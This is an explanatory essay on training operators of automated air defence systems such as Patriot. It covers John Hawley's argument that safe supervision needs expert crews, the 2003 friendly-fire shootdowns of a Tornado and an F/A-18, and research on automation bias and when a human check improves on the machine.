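# Training operators of automated military systems: over-trust, skill retention, certification and practice on hard cases

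## What operators of automated weapons do, and the argument for expert judgement

Automated air defence systems are weapons that find, sort and shoot at aircraft and missiles largely under computer control. The best-known American examples are Patriot, a truck-mounted system that the US Army has fielded since 1984, and Aegis, which the US Navy carries on warships. Their operators watch the system work and must step in when it goes wrong. They do little of the detecting, tracking and aiming that missile crews once did. How to train these operators became a pressing question for the US Army in 2003, when Patriot units in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft.

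In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the US Army psychologist John Hawley argues that automated weapons are safe only when experts operate them, and that short courses aimed at certification (an organisation's formal decision that a crew may do the job) do not produce experts. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the crews do.

### Supervisory control

Control of a machine comes in degrees. Under manual control, a person does most or all of the work. Under in-the-loop control, the machine does much of it, but a person keeps certain key functions and makes most of the decisions. Under supervisory control, which engineers also call on-the-loop control, the machine runs the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. Under full autonomy, nobody can guide or stop the machine. Hawley calls supervision "near-autonomous" when it is so loose that the operator does little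 except retain the power to overrule the machine, for instance by cancelling an attack.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that an operator who moves from in-the-loop to supervisory control no longer deals with the process directly, only with a computer that does. A Patriot operator sees a track rather than the aircraft itself. A track is the system's record of one detected object, with a position, a course and a label for what the object is and whose it is. If the label is wrong, the operator has to work that out from other evidence, much of which has come through the same computer.

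*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) defines supervisory control for air defence as five abilities: understanding how the mission, the system's settings and the crew's roles affect one another; adjusting the settings to suit the mission; monitoring the data and interpreting them correctly; responding appropriately; and adapting to new conditions.

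Patriot crews took on this role gradually. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, describes a weapon that began one step beyond its predecessor, the Hawk missile, and moved from manual to supervisory control as engineers added software to meet new threats. The Army's training, procedures and evaluation methods changed little.

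### One Patriot engagement

The basic fighting unit is the battery, which has a radar, a power plant, up to eight launchers and a control station in a shelter on the back of a truck. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the control station is the only part of the battery with people in it during an air battle. A tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant sit at the two weapon consoles, and a third soldier runs communications. When the officer authorises fire, the enlisted assistant launches the missile. The training course for the enlisted assistant's job lasts almost 20 weeks, according to the U.S. Army's job profile, *MOS 14E* (2019). A tactical director and an assistant coordinate five or six batteries from a battalion centre.

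According to the U.S. Army's (2007) handbook on air defence weapons, running a control station around the clock takes three such crews. In practice, the hours can be longer than that implies. Drzymala and colleagues report that operators in a theatre of war typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. The 15 serving crew members in their study had an average of 2.9 years' experience with Patriot.

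The radar faces a fixed sector and steers its beam electronically. An engagement begins when it detects an object, and the computer then opens a track.

The system then suggests whether the object is an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. To check the suggestion, an operator needs to know how each kind of object moves.

Identification is the separate question of whose object it is. The 1987 manual lists six possible labels, from "friend" through several weaker or special grades of friend to "unknown" and "hostile". The crew can let the machine assign the label or do it by hand. One source of evidence is an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically with the right code. The U.S. Army explains that, for the version on its shoulder-fired missiles, a correct reply marks a friend,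 but a wrong reply or none at all means only "unknown". The challenge therefore can't distinguish a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder from an enemy aircraft. People can add information the radar lacks, such as flight plans, orders or word from another headquarters.

A person or the system must then decide whether to fire. In an account from AFCENT, the US Air Force command for the Middle East, a Patriot soldier says the radar handles detection, identification, classification, tracking and guidance, which leaves the crew to judge whether they may engage a track. If so, the control computer sends a launch command to a launcher by cable or radio. The radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer steers it towards the target, as the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes. The crew can abort the missile until it reaches the target.

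In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. If the computer labels a friendly jet as an enemy missile, a crew in semi-automatic mode will shoot it down only if they wrongly approve the shot, but a crew in automatic mode has to step in quickly to save it. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

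The Army's first guidance to Patriot units came close to ruling out automatic mode against ordinary aircraft. But even Hawley, a critic of automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to work through step by step, and that a crew facing a large salvo could do harm by holding the system back. Reliance on automatic mode grew after Patriot was first used against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

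### Brittleness

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could let the computer run the engagement because there would be little else at that altitude to confuse it, and because almost any risk of error would have been tolerable in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets, drones and clutter. The mode it inherited is also nearly all-or-none, and an operator can influence the logic at only a few points once it is running.

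Engineers call software of this kind brittle because it handles ordinary situations well and unusual or ambiguous ones badly. A simplified example is a rule that sorts tracks by speed, height and angle of descent. A ballistic missile plunging towards a city fits only one class, and the rule classifies it correctly every time, faster than any person could. But a jet descending steeply towards its base, seen through interference, may produce measurements just inside the limits for a missile. The rule cannot detect that the case is unusual, so it returns an answer as it would for any other track.

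Hawley's 2007 review records that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or unit procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could.

Hawley calls operators brittle in the same sense if they have learned only rote drills, meaning fixed procedures practised until a crew can carry them out quickly and without deliberation. Drills cover the expected cases, which the software also covers. A crew trained this way therefore adds least in the situations where the machine is most likely to fail, so it is not worth much as a second check.

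### The argument

Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He served as an air defence officer in the early 1970s, worked on studies for Patriot's development from the end of that decade, and led the laboratory's examination of the 2003 shootdowns. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published his *Patriot Wars* in a series for practitioners. His argument has five premises, though he does not set them out formally.

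1. The system will sometimes be wrong. Crews have to learn from experience when it deserves trust and when it needs a closer look.
2. In those cases a person is the last check. The software cannot settle an ambiguous track, so somebody else must.
3. Checking well takes deep knowledge of the system, including how its software reaches its results, and of the tactical situation.
4. Routine duty and short, certification-led training do not build that knowledge. Before 2003, on Hawley's account, Army training concentrated on getting crews qualified for the duty roster and took successful drills as proof of readiness.
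5. Practice on "tough cases" does build it. These are hard cases: situations in training or testing where the evidence is ambiguous, the machine may be wrong and no drilled response settles the matter.

Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon is safe only when its operators are experts, and that becoming an expert takes long, hands-on practice on hard cases. He does not claim that good training makes a bad system safe. He also requires users who accept that the machine is fallible and a development process that lets engineers revise the design after people have tried it.

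He concludes from this that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The reasoning is that people supervise a weapon only if they make a difference to what it does. If the crew would approve whatever the computer recommends, or would fail to stop it in time, the outcome is the same as if the control station were empty. Military rules that require human control do not help if, as he complains, users think "a warm body" at the console is enough to meet the requirement. Hawley and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter standard, under which a decision to fire counts as human only if it rests on conscious problem solving and not on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation instead of checking other evidence.

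The corollary usefully corrects the idea that a person's presence is enough, but it slightly overstates the case. A poorly trained crew still chooses settings, passes on orders and may catch a blatant error. It can also do worse than no crew, by stopping a sound engagement against a real missile. Hawley recognises this opposite failure, in which operators trust the machine too little. The corollary does hold for subtle errors that expert judgement would have caught, where a crew without that judgement contributes nothing.

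### The evidence each premise needs

*Patriot Wars* is a practitioner's account. Hawley calls it "a mostly personal story" and speaks for himself, not for the Army. He had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and the 2003 shootdowns he describes bore him out. His account could still be right, and few people have watched one weapon for so long. But he wrote or co-wrote much of the public research on Patriot's operators, and agreement between his 2006, 2007 and 2017 papers is not independent confirmation.

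The easiest premise to document is that the system makes mistakes. Some accident reports and test results, from the 2003 shootdowns and earlier operational tests, show that the machine, and not just the crew, got a track wrong. In a 2007 review, Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that produce them, were still frequent in a later test of software the Army had written to fix the faults of 2003.

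Whether a person is really the last check depends on what other safeguards exist and whether they work in time. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that identification is redundant enough that no single soldier has to identify a track alone. According to Hawley, in 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot, though for ballistic missiles there is often no time to ask. The premise also assumes that a crew has the time and information to use its judgement, which depends on the system's design as much as on the crew.

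The third premise is that good checking takes deep knowledge. The best evidence for it would compare how operators who understand the system well and operators who understand it less well judge the same ambiguous tracks. Soldiers' opinions are easier to find. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias scored 3.0, near the bottom, though the most technically expert soldiers worried about it more than the rest. This ranking supports Hawley's view and comes from outside his team, but the researchers drew their list of problems partly from his publications, and the scores measure soldiers' beliefs rather than their performance.

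The fourth premise makes two claims, which need different evidence. The first is about how long courses last, what the certifying tests measure, and how certified crews cope with unexpected events. The same interviews support Hawley on this claim, since soldiers said that learning to interpret the system's behaviour took a great deal of training beyond certification. The second claim is about routine duty, and here the interviews weaken his case. Soldiers said they had picked up much of their knowledge of the system on deployment, by studying it themselves when they had time and access to the equipment. Duty evidently teaches something, but it may still fail to teach what matters most, because a system that works nearly all the time gives its operators few chances to see it fail.

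The argument depends most on the claim that hard cases build expertise, which is also the hardest claim to prove. Testing it requires experiments in which some crews practise on hard cases while others spend the same hours on conventional training, and both then face hard cases that neither has seen. In related work, *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes the development and validation of a desktop module intended to familiarise less experienced crews with how experts reason about engagements. The main question for any such study is whether the benefit carries over from the exercise to the console.

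That result affects which remedy to choose, but the first four premises do not depend on it. If the machine makes mistakes, people are the last check, and present training leaves them unready, then something has to change, whether or not practice on hard cases is the solution. If it isn't, the same premises would support restricting automatic mode or redesigning it. Hawley himself is more sure of the problem than of how to fix it. He writes that after 35 years with Patriot, he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon.

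## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Hawley's argument relies heavily on two accidents during the invasion of Iraq. In his 2007 review, he counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign. Nine hit Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. He repeated these figures in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). In *Patriot Wars*, though, he describes all 11 as "ballistic missile engagements". This wording is probably loose, because the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were firing at a different kind of missile.

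### The Tornado

The fullest public account of either accident is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic challenge and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

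The computer had made the original mistake. It classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

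The electronic challenge should have caught the mistake, but it failed at both ends. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted code and a simpler unencrypted one. The battery could send only the encrypted challenge because nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and some power failures produced no cockpit warning. Ground crew had found the encrypted mode working before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. If the transponder had lost power, the missing codes may have made no difference, although the board counted them as a contributory factor.

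The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

According to the British account, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board called this crew fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected the specific threats from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms. If they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed, so a more suspicious crew might have saved the aircraft by waiting.

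This is good evidence for Hawley's argument, but waiting is also risky. If the missile had been real, a crew that hesitated could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives. General caution is easy to teach, but it could make crews hesitate over real missiles too. The crew needed some way to tell that they should wait on this particular track.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to act. The British board put it at about one minute. Hawley's 2007 figure is less than ten seconds, but he gives it only as a passing example of how little time ballistic missiles allow, and nobody had taken the Tornado for a ballistic missile, so the British figure looks more reliable. The difference matters because a crew with a minute can query a neighbouring battery or watch what the track does next, while a crew with ten seconds can do little beyond what it has drilled, however good its judgement.

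The American explanation was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British version is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and if one failure is enough to get an aircraft shot down by its own side, something else has gone wrong too.

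### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before the system engaged it.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. Near Karbala, Patriot batteries were protecting the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced on Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded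 that the missile was heading for the battery. As the reports came in, the operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so returning the launchers to ready was enough to make the system fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

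Central Command's words, as they appear in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, fit this account. The centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles launched, and the staff had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. The Post paraphrased this as the centre ordering the launch of two missiles, which makes the decision sound more deliberate than it probably was. White radioed that he could see two launches and tried to evade the missiles. According to his father, who had spoken to Navy officials, they destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds.

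Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley wrote much the same in 2007 and 2011, but in 2017 he said that electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor that Patriot fired turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. In this version, the seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Stearns, 2008), a federal judge's order in a later lawsuit, mentions an Army finding that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery, which lends some support to the 2017 version.

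If the track was White's jet with the wrong label, an operator who called up its speed should have noticed that it was too slow for a ballistic missile. If the track was a phantom, its speed might have looked right, and training in reading the display might not have helped.

The closest view of the crews comes from Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) combines what he saw before the invasion with later accounts from mostly unnamed sources. Some details are unreliable. In one place he writes that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile, while the British inquiry established that it appeared as neither. But he was present for the weeks of false alarms in Kuwait, and his account makes it harder to argue that the crews trusted the machine because they had never seen it fail.

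False missile tracks kept appearing on the battalion's screens, and soldiers told Riggs they had never seen anything like them. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion tried to work out how to tell false tracks from real ones, but Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false ones for practice. A Patriot battery in Jordan had met similar problems before the war. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

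So the crews at Karbala knew that the system made mistakes. According to Riggs's sources, they were misled because White's track looked unlike any false track they had seen. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and it had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at the position of Echo Battery, the unit that fired. The operators could have pressed a tab to see how fast the object was flying, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

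The other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. The screens also began to show it as a ballistic missile, and Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, received orders to launch. Its officers, who were further from the front and had more time, waited, examined the flight data and did not fire. The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to do so.

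If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha's restraint is about the best available evidence that a crew's judgement can save an aircraft from a Patriot mistake. It is weaker evidence about training, because Alpha belonged to the same force as the other battery, Riggs mentions no difference in their preparation, and the two may have differed only in how much time they had.

### The dispute over the tactical director

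An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, because it judged that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. In his view, both crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and their commanders shared their faith in the system. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

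The commander of US naval forces in the region judged the director more harshly in a letter of August 2003. Parts of the letter became public when White's widow sued Raytheon, which, as Stearns recounts, used it to argue that the Army's conduct had caused the death. According to the naval commander, the director had apparently not checked the track's data before the launch, contrary to the air commander's instructions. After the launch, the director and others at the command centre had apparently failed to notice that the target was taking evasive action, and had not given the "hold fire" order that makes missiles destroy themselves in flight.

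Raytheon had an interest in blaming the Army, and no court tested these claims. Stearns dismissed the case in December 2008 because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing state secrets.

The board's criticism of what happened after the launch seems unfair. If White's father had the timing right, the director had under ten seconds to realise that missiles he may not have meant to fire were in the air, work out that the target was an aircraft, and stop them. The criticism of what happened before the launch is stronger, because checking the track's speed was simple and the instructions required it. But the predicted impact was only seconds away, and the track appeared to be heading for his own soldiers.

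The naval commander blamed the director only in part. He also described an "institutional failure, through training and doctrine" to prepare Patriot for airspace shared with the other services. An AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large surveillance radar, was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly at the time, but the Patriot units were not integrated with it. A working connection could have supplied the correct identification without relying more on the director's judgement.

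### The Army board and the laboratory's causal model

The Army board's reports are classified, and its criticisms of training are public mainly because Hawley quoted them. The board complained that training emphasised "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". It considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise the system requires. It also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users.

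In an internal information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), the U.S. Army conceded that problems with training and with connecting different systems "may have been a contributing factor" in friendly fire. Its public press statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), was milder. It listed satellite radios, better classification software and revised procedures among the improvements, and described the operators' training as extensive and highly realistic.

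In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who then commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help keeping crews alert through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted an explanation of how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, not another analysis of the two accidents, so the team built a causal model.

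The model begins with what the team calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated functions with little regard for the people who would supervise them, and left operators the tasks the machine could not handle. During design and testing, little effort went into working out what those tasks were, whether people could reasonably do them, or how to train for them.

The known misclassification fault, which training ignored, made this worse, as did the faith in technology that the board had noticed. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence. After Patriot's apparent success against Scud missiles in 1991, the soldiers who used it stopped pressing for a solution and came to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The branch's culture prized "trusting the system without question".

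Training then reinforced that trust. The Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up their equipment, as a routine to master, and evaluators tested only the routines. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at the batteries and the battalion command centres. According to the model, all of this led to automation bias. Crews monitored the system poorly and accepted its recommendations without much thought, including some in 2003 that were wrong.

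Most of the causes Hawley lists for the shootdowns are decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and he avoids putting too much of the blame on the crews.

### How well the accidents fit the model

The British inquiry gives the best outside support for the cultural part of the model. Its description of how crews learned to behave matches Hawley's almost word for word. The British and American investigators shared information, so both descriptions may come from the same American source. Still, the British board had no stake in Hawley's research, and it concluded that this way of training had contributed to two deaths.

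The inquiry also supports what Hawley says about known faults, since the crew had not practised recognising false alarms. The shootdown of White's F/A-18 fits less well, because Echo Battery's crew had weeks of direct experience with false tracks, even though they had no adequate training for them.

There is little evidence for the claim of inexperience. Hawley doesn't report how long anyone on duty in either accident had served. The British board called the Patriot crew fully trained, which is probably consistent with the Army board's remark about a limited standard. A crew can complete all the training the Army requires and still be unprepared if the Army requires too little, which is Hawley's complaint about certification.

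Automation bias does not fully explain the shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado checked other evidence by challenging the aircraft, but mistakenly treated its silence as confirmation of the computer's label. At Karbala the operators had what looked like corroboration from separate batteries, but the reports were not independent if interference had affected more than one radar, or if one site's report had shaped how operators at the next read their screen. In both cases people had some evidence besides the computer's label and gave it too much weight. Better training could address that, but it would have to teach crews how their sources of evidence can fail together, not just tell them to trust the computer less.

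Hawley's objection to the Army board can also be raised against his own model. His team knew the outcome of both incidents and worked backwards to conditions that could have produced them. Those conditions existed across the whole Patriot force. The Army alone had 41 active-duty batteries in the campaign, and nearly all of them got through it without hitting a friendly aircraft. The model explains why such accidents were likely, but it is less useful for explaining why they happened at these batteries on these two nights, and Hawley doesn't claim that it can explain this.

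### What two accidents can prove

The friendly-fire rate depends on the denominator. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements were friendly fire, a rate of 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. The Army pointed out that coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in the campaign, and two losses are very few by comparison. Neither figure measures how well the crews caught the system's mistakes. To measure that, one would need to know how often Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft or empty sky as a missile, and how often the crew then refused to fire.

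No such count is public, but Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If that is roughly right, something stopped nearly all of them from leading to a launch. Often it must have been the crew, though Riggs's story of the Raytheon employee shows that it sometimes took an outsider. This suggests that even poorly trained crews contribute something. They seem to have rejected many false tracks and failed on two that were unusually convincing.

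Rejecting a track can also be a mistake. The Army's record of nine hits out of nine covers only the Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army's history of the campaign does not fully explain why the system failed to target several others.

The accidents can't show how much training mattered compared with the other failures, because any one of several changes could have prevented each accident. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and tighter classification criteria or a short delay probably would have too. White might have survived if Patriot had been connected to the AWACS, if somebody had checked the track's speed, or if readying a launcher had not also meant firing it. The Army later fixed the launcher problem with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to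 consent explicitly to each engagement.

More documents might not settle the matter. Riggs found that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working when White died, so even the classified reports on his death may depend heavily on what people remembered.

### The 1992 warning

Hawley says the shootdowns did not surprise him. In a 1992 paper, he had set out what research into automation implied for air defence. He tried to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious, but failed. Twelve years later he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team then told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

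The original 1992 text was never published, so outsiders cannot check this. The version the Army released, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), discusses the 2003 shootdowns and cites research from the later 1990s, so it can't show what the 1992 text foresaw. An Army research note, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), does confirm that Hawley was working on the problem nine years before the war.

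Even if the warrant officer was right, a warning that a system will eventually shoot at the wrong target is a fairly safe prediction if it gives no date. Hawley makes the more modest claim that specialists in his field are good at predicting which kinds of errors people will make with a machine, but very weak at predicting when or how often.

The Army had warnings besides this paper and its own operational tests. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems when air defence systems tried to tell friend from foe. He said fixing them "clearly was not a priority".

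## Over-trust: what it is and whether training reduces it

Hawley and the Army's board of inquiry both thought that crews had trusted Patriot too much in 2003. They were assuming that there is a right amount of trust, and Hawley's remedy depends on training being able to bring crews closer to it. Psychologists have studied both assumptions for decades, mostly with civilians.

### Over-trust and its relatives

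Over-trust means relying on an automated system more than its reliability in that situation justifies. A system can be very reliable overall but poor at one kind of case. An operator may therefore be right to accept Patriot's label for a ballistic missile but wrong to accept its label for an object descending towards a friendly airfield. Operators have calibrated trust when their reliance rises and falls with the system's reliability in each kind of situation.

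Operators can over-trust a machine through automation bias, which means accepting its output instead of checking it, or through complacency, which means monitoring it too little because it has worked well so far. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator makes the first kind by approving a shot at a friendly jet because the screen labels it a missile, and the second by overlooking an enemy aircraft because the computer never flagged it. The distinction is less clear in automatic mode, where the system can shoot down a friendly jet if the crew does nothing.

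The opposite fault is under-trust, which researchers who study AI advice often call algorithm aversion.

Reliance can also be justified and still end badly. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle of climb better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. If the computer failed on one launch and the aircraft crashed into the sea, the pilot would still have been right to leave the stick alone.

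An accident proves over-trust only if the crew had evidence, or could have got it in time, that this case was different. By that standard, the operators at Karbala over-trusted Patriot if the track was Lieutenant White's mislabelled jet, but may only have been unlucky if it was a convincing phantom.

### When a human check helps

Suppose a machine recommends firing at a series of tracks, and an operator can override each recommendation. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the chance that the operator overrides a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the operator overrides a right one. For each recommendation, the operator then prevents *p* × *h* wrong shots on average, and lets (1 − *p*) × *f* real threats through. If a wrong shot costs *W* and a missed threat costs *M*, the operator does more good than harm when

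*p* × *h* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

Rearranging this gives

*h* / *f* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*M* / *W*)

The left side, *h* / *f*, is how many times as likely the operator is to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The right side grows as the machine's errors get rarer. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and the two mistakes are equally serious, the inequality holds only if the operator is more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one.

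Here is an invented example with 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 20 are wrong:

| Crew | *h* | *f* | Wrong shots prevented (of 20) | Real threats let through (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 5% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 60% | 20% | 12 | 196 |
| Skilled | 60% | 1% | 12 | about 10 |

The passive crew is nearly useless but does no harm. The suspicious crew prevents twelve times as many wrong shots as the passive crew, but it improves on the unaided machine only if a wrong shot is more than 16 times as bad as a missed threat. The skilled crew prevents the same number of wrong shots as the suspicious crew, and it improves on the unaided machine even if a wrong shot is slightly less bad than a missed threat.

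Teaching distrust is therefore different from teaching discrimination, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Telling a passive crew to be more careful will probably raise *h*, but it will raise *f* too, and *f* applies to 980 cases while *h* applies to 20. An instructor who tests the crew only on cases where the machine is wrong will see a large improvement whether the crew has learned distrust or discrimination. To find out which, the instructor also has to include plenty of cases where the machine is right and count how many the crew rejects.

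The passive crew isn't necessarily over-trusting, either. If it can't tell good recommendations from bad, accepting nearly all of them may be the best it can do, and its problem is a lack of skill or information. Hawley's phrase "a de facto fully automated system" describes this crew well. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the suspicious crew does much worse than a fully automated system, so the phrase doesn't describe it.

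The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for an operator to improve on it. Suppose better software makes only 2 wrong recommendations in 1,000. The skilled crew, with the same *h* and *f* as before, now prevents about one wrong shot and still lets about ten real threats through. Unless a wrong shot is at least eight times as bad as a missed threat, the crew should not override the machine.

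But errors are seldom spread evenly, and a crew can exploit that. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors fall among 50 recommendations of a recognisable kind, say those about lone objects descending towards a friendly airfield without answering the electronic challenge. A crew could accept all the other recommendations and treat these 50 with the suspicious crew's crude caution, overriding 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It would prevent nine wrong shots and let seven real threats through. This crew is no better than the suspicious crew at judging an individual track, but it knows which kind of recommendation is more likely to be wrong. Hawley's premise that a good check takes deep knowledge of the system is most convincing in this form.

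The arithmetic leaves out some practical factors. A crew with a minute to spare can wait for more data instead of overriding the system, and failing to intercept a missile headed for empty desert does little harm.

### Changing how much people trust a machine without improving their judgement

Research on AI advice draws much the same distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Neither asking people how much they trust a system nor counting how often they follow it measures this ability.

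In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), overriding an AI's advice made participants less accurate. The advice was right in 75% of trials, so they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of it. In 20.8% of all trials they overrode right advice, and in 9.7% they overrode wrong advice, which lowered their accuracy to about 64%. In the terms used above, *f* was about 28% and *h* about 39%, so they were only 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. With a quarter of the advice wrong and both mistakes equally serious, that ratio had to be above 3 for overriding to help.

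The experiment also varied how the AI presented its advice. Richer displays made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at noticing when its advice was wrong. From one display to another, the rate at which people overrode right advice fell from 32% to 23%, and the rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 44% to 35%.

### The objection that experience does not cure the bias

The most serious objection to Hawley's remedy comes from his own field. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They attributed both problems largely to how people divide their attention,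 and said complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and the automated task competes with the manual ones.

If that is right, a veteran Patriot operator might do little better than a new one. More recent experiments with professionals suggest that the veteran would do better, though not by enough.

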